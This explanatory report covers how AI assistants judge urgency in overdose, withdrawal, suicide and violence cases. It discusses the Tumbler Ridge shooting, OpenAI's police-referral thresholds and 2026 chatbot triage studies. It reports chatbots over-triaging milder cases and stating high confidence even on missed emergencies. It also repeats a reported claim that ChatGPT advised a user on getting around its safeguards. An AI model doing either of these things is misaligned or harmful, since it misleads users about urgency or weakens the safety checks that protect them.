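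Paracetamol, called acetaminophen in North America, is the standard example of the second kind. After an overdose, a person may feel well while liver damage develops. An effective antidote exists, but it works best before the person looks ill. *Out-of-hospital assessment and triage of paracetamol (acetaminophen) exposure*, a 2025 consensus guideline by Fox, Dalton and colleagues, attributes some fatal cases of liver failure to missed diagnoses and delays in treatment. It stresses the need for an accurate history, because there may be no other evidence at first.

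The urgency level should therefore depend on how much time remains for treatment to prevent the harm. A person who took an overdose an hour ago and feels fine can be a more urgent case than someone who has been vomiting since yesterday after a bad meal. If an assistant waits for symptoms before advising hospital, the hours when the antidote works best could pass. There is also some hope here for a person who has taken an overdose and regrets it, because treatment is most likely to work if they go to hospital at once, while they still feel well.

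Time without symptoms is sometimes reassuring, but an adviser has to know which substance is involved before treating "I feel fine" as good news. According to *Iron ingestion*, an American guideline for poison centres, people who have swallowed iron and still feel well after a certain interval are unlikely to become ill. Mégarbane and colleagues warn that no clinical rule can yet confirm that a poisoning is harmless, and they suggest intensive care for some patients with few or no symptoms if the substance can cause organ failure.

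### Severity scores and withdrawal scales

The Poisoning Severity Score grades how ill a poisoned person is: 0 (no symptoms), 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (death). It is a chart of signs, symptoms and laboratory results for each body system, and WHO's *Poisoning Severity Score* (2007) explains that the most severe finding sets the overall grade. Fourteen poison centres graded the same 371 cases while developing the score.

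The student with the painkillers would score 0 on the evening of her overdose. *The evaluation of acute physiology and chronic health evaluation II score* points out that the chart doesn't include the type or quantity of poison, which are the first things a poison centre asks about. Researchers also often assign the grade afterwards. For example, *Independent risk factors for clinically significant acute poisoning in children* based the grade on each child's worst condition during the whole hospital stay, which nobody can know during the first call.

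Cairns (2017), in *Poisoning severity score*, calls the score the best available way to compare poisonings between substances and countries, but notes that its designers did not intend it to predict outcomes. Mégarbane and colleagues recommend against using it for telephone triage or at the first medical contact, partly because raters often grade the same case differently. Newer scores try to predict death but need measurements. The new-Poisoning Mortality Score, which Lee and colleagues tested in a 2024 study summarised by the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology, uses nine facts. A user could type four of them (age, sex, intent and type of substance). The other five are blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and level of alertness.

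Two widely used scales grade withdrawal, the illness that follows when a dependent person stops taking a drug. The Clinical Institute Withdrawal Assessment for Alcohol, revised (CIWA-Ar) covers alcohol, and the Clinical Opiate Withdrawal Scale (COWS) covers opioids such as heroin and strong prescription painkillers. On both, a clinician rates each item and adds up the points.

| | CIWA-Ar | COWS |
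|---|---|---|
| Items | 10 | 11 |
| A user could report | Nausea, anxiety, headache | One item, and part of four others |
| An examiner has to see or test | Tremor, agitation, disorientation | Six items, and part of four others |
| Agreement between raters | Correlation above 0.8; intraclass correlation 0.73 | Not measured in the studies below |
| Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.85 | 0.78 and 0.79 |

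The CIWA-Ar figures come from earlier research quoted in two studies of men in hospital for alcohol dependence, *Prevalence and clinical correlates of aggressive behavior in male inpatients* and *Efficacy of Group Music Therapy Based on Emotion-Regulation Skills on Male Inpatients*. A plain correlation can stay high when one nurse always gives more points than another, so the lower figure may be the better guide. The COWS alphas come from the original validation in 46 volunteers, described in *French-Canadian Translation and Cultural Adaptation of the Clinical Opiate Withdrawal Scale*, and from 66 patients in *Validation of the Korean version of the Clinical Opiate Withdrawal Scale*. Alpha measures whether the items of a scale rise and fall together, not whether two clinicians would give the same patient the same score.

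Clinicians use the scales to monitor a patient whose problem they already know and to adjust the medicine. Neither scale has items for three things that matter for urgency: how long ago the person stopped, whether they have had withdrawal seizures before, and whether anyone is with them. Even in hospital, some patients are too ill to score. *Should the CIWA-Ar be the standard monitoring strategy for alcohol withdrawal syndrome* found that staff used the CIWA-Ar on only 54 of 97 intensive-care patients in withdrawal, and less often on those with a breathing tube.

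Self-report is still somewhat informative. In the Korean study, the clinicians' scores correlated at 0.74 with a scale that patients filled in themselves. An assistant could reasonably ask about sweating, shaking and vomiting, but it should not add the answers into a CIWA-Ar total. The total would be too low without the examiner's items, and a user might decide to wait because of it.

### Why stopping heavy drinking can be an emergency

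Alcohol dampens brain activity. The brain of someone who drinks heavily every day adapts by becoming more excitable, and if the person stops suddenly, it becomes overactive because alcohol is no longer dampening it. At first they may shake, sweat and feel anxious. Some go on to have seizures or delirium tremens, a state of severe confusion that often comes with hallucinations, fever and a racing heart, and can be fatal without treatment. The worst symptoms may not appear until days after the last drink.

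A user who writes, "Poured it all away yesterday. Day one! Hands are shaking but I'm determined," may be in alcohol withdrawal and may need to see a doctor the same day. They need an ambulance if they have a seizure, become confused or start seeing things that aren't there. Rather than only congratulating them, an assistant should ask how much they usually drink, when they last drank and whether stopping has ever caused a seizure or confusion. It can support the decision to quit and explain that a doctor can make quitting safer with medicine or a gradual reduction.

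Suddenly stopping some sedatives carries a similar danger. Opioid withdrawal can be very unpleasant but is usually less dangerous in itself, although severe vomiting or diarrhoea needs medical care. The greater risk often comes afterwards, because the body loses its tolerance and taking the previous amount again can be fatal.

### How intoxication changes the other judgements

Alcohol and many other drugs weaken restraint. A person who has had suicidal thoughts for months may act on them after drinking, and someone who is angry with a partner may become violent while intoxicated. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts and then says they have been drinking, that is a reason to treat the situation as more urgent, even if their plans have not changed.

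What intoxicated people say is also less reliable. They may not remember how many tablets they took, or whether they had taken others earlier. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* notes that self-reported cases in research data may lack details of timing, dose and substance. A denial of suicidal intent deserves only limited trust when the person is sober, and less when they are drunk. Clinicians commonly repeat a psychiatric assessment once the patient is sober, and they keep the patient safe until then.

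Withdrawal, like intoxication, can resemble psychosis. *Sex difference in alcohol withdrawal syndrome* lists the ten items of the CIWA-Ar, an alcohol withdrawal scale, and three of them concern disturbances of touch, hearing and sight. If a user reports feeling insects crawling on their skin, an assistant should ask when they last drank, and treat it as an emergency if they have just stopped after drinking heavily.

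The opposite mistake is to attribute the symptoms of another condition to alcohol. A head injury or low blood sugar can also make someone unsteady, confused or sleepy, or slur their speech. Drinking makes both more likely, because drunk people fall and alcohol can lower blood sugar. A user who writes "He's just drunk, he's sleeping it off" may be describing a man with bleeding inside his skull. It helps to ask whether he has fallen or hit his head, whether he takes insulin or another diabetes medicine, and whether he wakes properly when someone shakes his shoulder.

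### What an assistant can ask

An assistant can ask all six of the poison centre's questions by text, starting with the danger signs in case the person stops replying. If someone writes "I took my pills and now I just want to sleep", a sensible first reply would ask whether they are having trouble staying awake or breathing, what they took and whether it was more than usual. If the answers suggest an overdose, the assistant should immediately advise them to get emergency help and leave further details to the responders.

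Typing is a poor guide to how alert someone is, because misspelled, disjointed messages may come from a drugged user or from someone typing on a bus. The user is also often not the patient. In the Belgian calls, only 16% of callers had been exposed themselves, while 52% were relatives. A relative or friend in the room can try to wake the person, watch their breathing and read the label on the packet, so "Is anyone with you?" is one of the most useful early questions.

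Users will leave some questions unanswered. If the user doesn't know how much a child swallowed, the assistant should assume the child swallowed the most that could be missing from the packet. If an adult stops replying after describing an overdose, the assistant should not assume the danger has passed.

Intoxication needs its own risk domain because a substance can be the whole emergency, as it is for the student with the painkillers, who needs treatment whatever her state of mind. In other conversations, intoxication works better as a modifier that changes the urgency of a different danger. If a drunk user described suicidal thoughts, an assistant could record them under self-harm, note the drinking, and follow the rule that intoxication may raise the urgency level but never lower it. If the user later said "I was only drunk when I wrote that", the assistant would ask again and keep the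 earlier urgency level until the user had answered sober.

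## How are threats of violence assessed, and when are police told?

Suicidal thoughts, psychosis and poisoning mainly endanger the user, but when a user threatens violence, the person in most danger is usually someone else, who may not know about the conversation. The assistant can't warn that person, so its developer has to judge how serious the threat is and then decide whether to break the user's confidence and tell the police.

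### Three tools with different purposes

Professionals choose a method according to how far ahead they need to look and what they want to prevent.

| | Brøset Violence Checklist | HCR-20 | Threat assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this patient likely to become violent in the next 24 hours? | What might make this person violent in the coming months, and what would prevent it? | Is this person preparing an attack? |
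| Who uses it | Nurses on psychiatric wards | Clinicians in secure hospitals and prisons | Teams of school or workplace staff, clinicians and police |
| Evidence | Six kinds of behaviour on the ward | Records and interviews, covering 20 risk factors | What the person has said and done, and what others know |

A nurse using the Norwegian Brøset checklist gives a patient one point for each of six behaviours: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. Staff should prepare for violence if the score is three or more. Almvik, Woods and Rasmussen tested the checklist on 109 patients in *The Brøset Violence Checklist* (2000). A score of two or more had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 92%, and agreement between raters was moderate (kappa 0.44).

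The checklist is useful because nurses can act on it at once, by moving a patient to a quieter room or staying close by. In *Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards* (2008), a randomised trial on Swiss wards, Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues found that severe aggressive incidents fell by 41% where nurses used the checklist.

The HCR-20 has ten items about the person's history, such as earlier violence, five about their current state and five about their future circumstances. Assessors decide which items matter for this person instead of simply adding them up, describe how violence might come about and plan how to prevent it. This method is called structured professional judgement. Trained raters generally agree well, though most of the reliability studies are small.

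*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled results for the HCR-20 and similar tools. Of the people the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% later committed violence, compared with 9% of those rated low risk. Sensitivity was 92% but specificity was only 36%, so the tools were better at identifying people who were unlikely to be violent than those who would be.

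These figures came mostly from patients and prisoners, and they imply that about a third of the people assessed went on to be violent. If one assistant user in 10,000 were going to be violent, roughly one in 7,000 of the users flagged by a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would be violent.

An assistant also lacks most of the evidence these tools use, such as a patient's shouting or criminal record. In a chat, a "verbal threat" may be dialogue for a crime novel. Someone could build a checklist for chat users, but they would have to test it on them before assuming that any of these error rates apply.

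Threat assessment is a closer model because it starts with something a person said or did that worried someone. The US Secret Service developed much of it from studies of people who attacked public figures and schools. Its investigators distinguish making a threat from posing one, because many people who make threats never intend to act and some attackers never threaten anyone.

The Secret Service's *Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues, 2002) examined 37 school attacks in the United States. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack, but only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their target. Attackers might now tell an assistant about such plans. The study covered only attacks that happened, so it doesn't estimate how many teenagers talk about an attack and never carry one out. Nobody can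 calculate a meaningful sensitivity for threat assessment (the share of planned attacks it detects) either, because planned attacks are very rare and a team that suspects one tries to stop it.

### Transient and substantive threats

American schools need a way to handle threats without calling the police about every angry remark. The psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia developed the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, which divide threats into two groups. A transient threat is a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger, with no lasting intent to hurt anyone. A threat is substantive if the intent to harm lasts beyond the moment, or if the school's team is unsure whether it does.

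The school's team works through five steps:

1. Interview the pupil who made the threat and any witnesses, and record the exact words.
2. If the threat is transient, resolve it through an explanation, a retraction or an apology.
3. If it is substantive, protect the possible victims and warn them and their parents. A threat to hit someone is "serious", and a threat to kill, rape or badly injure is "very serious".
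4. For a very serious threat, arrange a mental health assessment and a police investigation.
5. Write a safety plan, and check later that it is working.

In *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (2004), Cornell, Sheras and colleagues reported on 188 threats in 35 schools. Teams resolved 70% of them as transient, and as far as principals knew, no pupil went on to carry out a threat to kill. Such attacks are so rare that this result can't show that the teams would have caught one. The evidence that the guidelines reduce overreaction is better. In a randomised trial of 40 schools, pupils who made threats were much less likely to be given a long suspension, and more likely to receive counselling, if their school used the guidelines.

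The distinction works well for easy cases in a chat. "I'm going to kill my brother, he ate my leftovers" is transient, and responding with a warning about the police would be absurd. A harder case is a user who has complained about a former manager for three weeks, then asks what time the office opens and writes that "Friday will fix it". No sentence is an explicit threat, but the resentment has lasted and the user has begun to mention a place and a day.

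It is harder to judge whether someone means a retraction in a chat than in a school, because a teacher can watch the pupil afterwards and ask his friends. A user may take back a threat because the assistant's tone has changed, or to avoid losing the account. An explanation that fits the rest of the conversation deserves some weight, but an assistant shouldn't dismiss a threat that names a person and a date just because the user then says "just kidding".

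### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The law on warning people about threats against them developed around psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational, and about two months later he killed Tarasoff. Nobody had warned her or her parents.

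Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control what another person does or to warn a possible victim. Some special relationships are exceptions, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient is one of them. A therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* had told the police, and the court still allowed the victim's family to sue.

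Legislatures and later courts narrowed the duty. California now makes therapists liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Many other states have similar conditions. Some permit therapists to warn but don't require it, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to create such a duty.

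A threat against a crowd fits these conditions poorly. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a child within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not identified a particular child. Washington's Supreme Court, however, extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed professionals to break confidentiality when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group.

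School attackers seldom threaten their targets directly, so a threat assessor who waited for a named victim before acting would miss most of them. In California, a therapist who waited that long may still be within the law.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, that she had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some saw them as warning signs, but the company didn't tell the police.

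On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the B.C. government (2026).

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had then found that the user had broken the company's rules. They had also considered referring her to law enforcement, but the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

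A lower threshold for suspending an account than for telling police makes sense in principle, because suspension does less harm than sending police to someone's door. But suspension is weak protection. It takes away a tool but leaves the person's anger and weapons, and the developer may lose sight of the person. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released her name. School threat assessors know the same problem from expulsions, since an expelled pupil may be just as dangerous as before and nobody at the school sees him any more.

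The June threshold was closer to the law for therapists than to threat assessment. It required signs of planning, which a user may never mention to an assistant. Still, the reviewers may not have been careless. The case is famous because a massacre followed, and many other people write about shootings because they are frightened, angry or working on a screenplay. Judging the threshold fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI suspended that year and what those users went on to do.

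### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco in April, and people present at the shooting filed 30 more on September 2. British Columbia and the local school board sued on September 21. By mid-November there were 41 suits over the shooting, according to The Logic's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026).

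British Columbia wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school, and bases its case on *Tarasoff*. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts eight legal claims in the province's complaint. One is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn police. Another, negligent undertaking, is that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. A third is that OpenAI let a user it had suspended for violent misuse regain access to ChatGPT.

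Very little of this has reached the stage of proof.

| Point | Positions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspended the account in June 2025 and did not tell police | Both sides agree | Admitted |
| Reviewers saw a credible threat and recommended telling police | Plaintiffs allege it; OpenAI says the case fell short of its threshold | Untested |
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or his staff overruled the safety team | Plaintiffs allege it; OpenAI says he took no part in the decision | Untested |
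| One call to police could have prevented the attack | British Columbia alleges it | Untested |
| OpenAI designed GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, to reinforce violent thoughts | Plaintiffs allege it | Untested |
| OpenAI had a duty like a psychotherapist's | Plaintiffs argue it; OpenAI says the duty covers only licensed psychotherapists | No ruling yet |

The allegation about Lehane comes from the September suits. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The claim about prevention comes from the province's complaint, which CP24 quotes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). That claim will be hard to prove because it depends on what the police would have found eight months before the attack and what they could lawfully have done. The complaint about GPT-4o's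 design comes from an April suit that Michigan Public (2026) quotes.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting police, but on November 18 the company asked the court to dismiss all the suits. According to The Logic, the company also argues that the First Amendment, the US constitutional protection for speech, covers conversations with chatbots.

The plaintiffs answer that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users. The comparison is partly fair, because people do confide in assistants as they would in a therapist. However, a therapist takes on a particular patient, examines them and can see them again. OpenAI's strongest link to this user may be that its staff had read her messages and made a decision about her.

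The release of the chats may soon settle part of the dispute. On December 3, a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that they be released on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Mother Jones had already published parts of them, citing unnamed sources, and reported that ChatGPT had advised the user on how to get around its safeguards. The logs can show how specific her messages were, but not who at OpenAI made which decisions. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

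### What OpenAI changed

Before the attack, OpenAI's public criterion was an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that the company "may" refer a case to police if reviewers found such a threat.

O'Leary's letter described looser criteria for referring cases to police. A case can now qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of the violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had suspended in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a suspension.

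She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. If so, a second review of the user's old chats might have found that they met the new criteria before the user died. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to do this kind of review for every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Any developer that lowers a threshold for danger to life should also reassess its recent cases.

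OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current procedure. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The wording on police is firmer than in 2025. The company now says "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

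OpenAI's criteria no longer require a stated target, means and timing, which brings them closer to threat assessment. But they still use the word "imminent", which doesn't fit planned attacks well. Eight months passed between the suspension and the shooting. If OpenAI would now refer the June account, it must be reading "imminent" more broadly than most people would, or relying on signs of danger that it has not described. A school team would avoid the problem by asking whether the person is moving towards violence and who could interrupt that.

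### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI also didn't say how many users or conversations the cases came from.

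The number therefore fits very different levels of performance. Take a round 200 referrals and two invented cases:

| | Careful system | Poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Referred users who were planning violence | 120 | 10 |
| All users who were planning violence | 130 | 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 2.5% |

A rise in the next quarter would be just as ambiguous. It could result from more dangerous users, a lower threshold, better detection or more people using ChatGPT.

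The outcomes of referrals would help, but they need careful interpretation. An arrest doesn't prove that an attack was coming, and a referral that leads to no charge may still have prevented one, for instance because the police visited and a relative locked away a gun. One of the two news reports that OpenAI offered as evidence concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt. The published facts don't show whether the referral saved a child's life or led to the detention of a man who would have done nothing.

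Referrals also differ from government requests to the company because a referral may bring someone to police attention for the first time, whereas an authority making a request is already interested in the user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests and 146 requests for chat content from governments in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending the chat denies the user further help with a plan, but it also ends the chance to calm them down or learn more, so the company should then review the conversation.

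The report would be much more useful if it included the numbers of accounts flagged, reviewed, suspended and referred, and what police found in each group of referrals. OpenAI could also have outside assessors read a random sample of the cases it decided not to refer. Without that, nobody can estimate how many dangerous users the company misses.

### Other developers

Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy allowed the company to disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Google's policy on government requests allows the company to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and mentions bomb threats and school shootings. Meta states in the rules for its social networks that it works with law enforcement when it sees "a genuine risk of physical harm or direct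 threats to public safety".

All three texts permit the company to act, but none specifies who reviews a conversation with an assistant, how specific a threat must be or whether the user must name a victim. OpenAI's account is more detailed on each of these points, though OpenAI published much of that detail only after a disaster and under government pressure.

Developers' instructions to their models are separate from their decisions about when to call the police. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to direct people to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. This instruction doesn't cover when Anthropic's staff should call the police about a user who ignores that advice.

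### The privacy objection

People tell assistants things they have told nobody else, including violent thoughts that frighten them. If they expect the company to report these thoughts to the police, they may stop writing about them, and the assistant can then no longer steer them towards help. Referral also requires software to scan everyone's conversations, though almost all users are harmless. A mistaken referral can bring armed officers to the home of a novelist or a person in distress.

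Some evidence supports the first worry. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states with different laws for therapists and found that a mandatory duty to warn was associated with 5% more homicides. Patients may have hidden their thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. State homicide rates change for many reasons, so the comparison can't establish either explanation. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always means less violence.

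Defenders of referral reply that confidentiality has never been absolute. Therapists break it to prevent a killing, and good therapists tell patients this at the start. The Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of private messages, makes a similar exception. It lets online providers voluntarily disclose messages to American authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. But Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

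The reply is persuasive for a specific and credible threat to someone's life. It is much weaker for a user who is merely angry or morbid, and looser criteria mean that more such people could be reported to the police. Privacy laws elsewhere may also be stricter. Jeong Ho-seon (정, 2026), a South Korean lawyer, notes that his country's law doesn't require private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime. A company there that voluntarily hands over a user's chats may have to prove an urgent danger to life or health. It could be sued for negligence if it doesn't report the user and for breach of privacy if it does.

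Jeong also argues that in these cases a company that searches for dangerous users may take on more responsibility than one that never looks, which could discourage companies from looking. He says developers should settle in advance what evidence justifies a referral and who decides, and keep a record that nobody can alter later.

The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Police should receive both sides of the relevant exchange, because a violent paragraph looks very different if the assistant had just asked for the next scene of a thriller. To protect the user's privacy, the developer should leave out unrelated conversations, such as those about his health or marriage.

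## How well do current assistants judge urgency from a single message?

An assistant usually has to judge urgency before any human reviewer sees the conversation, and often from the first message alone. Researchers test this by giving models written cases. Clinicians agree on the urgency of each case in advance, or the researchers set it themselves. In tests from 2026, most models recognised most emergencies but recommended faster care than the milder cases needed. One consumer product missed about half of the emergencies in its test, though that figure comes from only two medical scenarios.

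### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

The broadest psychiatric evidence comes from Weilnhammer and colleagues, who tested 15 models from eight developers in late March 2026. They chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a danger, such as depression with a risk to dependants. GPT-5.4 wrote a case for each combination at each of four urgency levels, and a psychiatrist on the team checked all 112 cases.

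Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them. The message had to contain every fact needed to choose the level, so the typical one was 564 words long, compared with 11 words for a message like "I took my pills and now I just want to sleep". The chatbots could not ask questions and had to pick one of the four levels. Six of the 1,680 trials produced no usable answer.

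| Correct level | Chatbots chose it | Chatbots chose a more urgent level | Chatbots chose a less urgent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care or a routine appointment | 46.2% | 53.8% | Not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Emergency care now | 94.4% | Not possible | 5.5% |

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The other 23 were missed emergencies, out of 415 emergency trials. On the cases that needed an assessment within a week, nine of the 15 chatbots did worse than random guessing, and four got none right.

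The chatbots differed a great deal, as this selection shows.

| Chatbot | Accuracy across all levels | Accuracy on "within a week" cases | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 71.8% | 48.1% | 1 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 46.4% | 1 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 28.6% | 1 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 32.1% | 0 of 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.8% | 14.3% | 6 of 28 |
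| Qwen3-235B | 49.1% | 14.3% | 8 of 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 7.1% | 0 of 28 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B account for 14 of the 23 missed emergencies. Without these two models, the under-triage rate would be about 2.5%. GPT-5.4 missed none, but it also recommended emergency care for 21 of the 28 people who could have waited a day or two. A chatbot that always answered "emergency" would also have missed none. With only 28 emergency cases and 15 chatbots, the true average under-triage rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

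Some of the over-triage may come from the answer key. The clinicians who rated the same cases reached a clear verdict on 11 of those written as "within a week" and moved five of them up to "24 to 48 hours". On the cases with clear verdicts, the chatbots over-triaged 23% of the time by the clinicians' standard and 36% by the original answer key. But they did worse on emergencies by the clinicians' standard, missing 35 of 430 (8.1%). Accuracy was still lowest for "within a week", though only six cases remained at that level.

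The clinicians are also an imperfect standard, since the kappa for their agreement with each other was 0.50. They rated 12 cases in about 20 minutes, and only one of the 50 is recorded as a psychiatrist, although the specialty of 38 is unknown. On average, a chatbot and a clinician chose the same level 58% of the time, close to the 63% for two clinicians.

A grant from the UK AI Security Institute funded the study, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft also employs two of the researchers and has a contract with a third. Its assistant, Copilot, was not tested. The researchers have promised to release the cases, prompts and raw answers.

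### The emergencies they missed

In all 23 missed emergencies, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Seven chatbots made this mistake on the same case, a person with severe panic disorder who had eaten too little for five days, had barely slept and could not stay safe without supervision. Five missed a case of sudden delirium in someone with advanced dementia who was refusing food, fluids and essential medicine.

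The chatbots' written explanations usually described how ill the person was, then cited the absence of a classic danger sign, such as a suicide plan or violence. Qwen3-235B's explanation fit this pattern in the case of a parent whose depression had left three young children without proper food or supervision. The pattern recurs in seven of the nine missed cases, although a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. An assistant should therefore treat "can't eat, drink or stay safe" as a discriminator regardless of the answers about suicide.

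A few misses were stranger. One case described a man who had tried to force his way into a neighbour's home with a knife, heard voices giving him orders and said he would act when released. Llama 4 Maverick described the risk as immediate but chose "24 to 48 hours".

The researchers also asked each chatbot how confident it was. The chatbots answered "high" in 96% of trials, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a developer could not use stated confidence to decide which cases a human should check.

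### Good order, misplaced cut-offs

A chatbot can rank cases well by urgency but still assign them the wrong urgency levels. Suppose four people need, in order, routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 48 hours and an ambulance. The chatbot labels them, in the same order, "within a week", "within 48 hours", "ambulance" and "ambulance". It never places a milder case above a more serious one, but only the last label is right.

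The 15 chatbots behaved much like this. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, to compare each chatbot's order with the correct one. Tau was between 0.79 and 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. A statistical model fitted the answers better when each chatbot had its own cut-offs between levels. Letting the chatbots also differ in how well they told the levels apart hardly improved the fit. Most cut-offs were too low, so the chatbots often moved to a more urgent level on too little evidence.

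If the cut-offs are the problem, relabelling the answers should help. For each chatbot, the researchers found the relabelling rules that gave the highest accuracy without changing the order of the urgency levels. For example, a rule might change "within 48 hours" to "within a week". The researchers then applied the same rules to the chatbots' answers to new messages written by GPT-5.4. Average accuracy for the 13 chatbots still available rose from 51% to 68%, and none of them caught fewer emergencies.

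The new messages described the same 112 cases, so the gain might be smaller on other cases. Relabelling also can't separate people whom a chatbot has put at the same level. In the example above, it can't identify which of the two people labelled "ambulance" needs one.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. The researchers speculate that developers may have trained models to be cautious about mental health, or that the training text may contain many stories in which someone gets worse.

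### ChatGPT Health and the 51.6% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature within ChatGPT, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began a three-day test of it, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). At the time, the feature ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, in its reasoning mode.

The researchers used two versions of each of their 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They also varied the patient's race and sex, a comment from a friend or relative, and obstacles such as lack of insurance. The 60 vignettes produced 960 answers. The four urgency levels resembled those in the psychiatric study, except that the second level meant seeing a doctor within weeks.

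ChatGPT Health was most accurate at the middle urgency levels, where the psychiatric chatbots were least accurate. Among cases with one clearly correct answer, it was right for 93% of those that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could manage at home, mostly by one level, and chose too low an urgency level in 33 of its 64 answers to emergency cases (51.6%).

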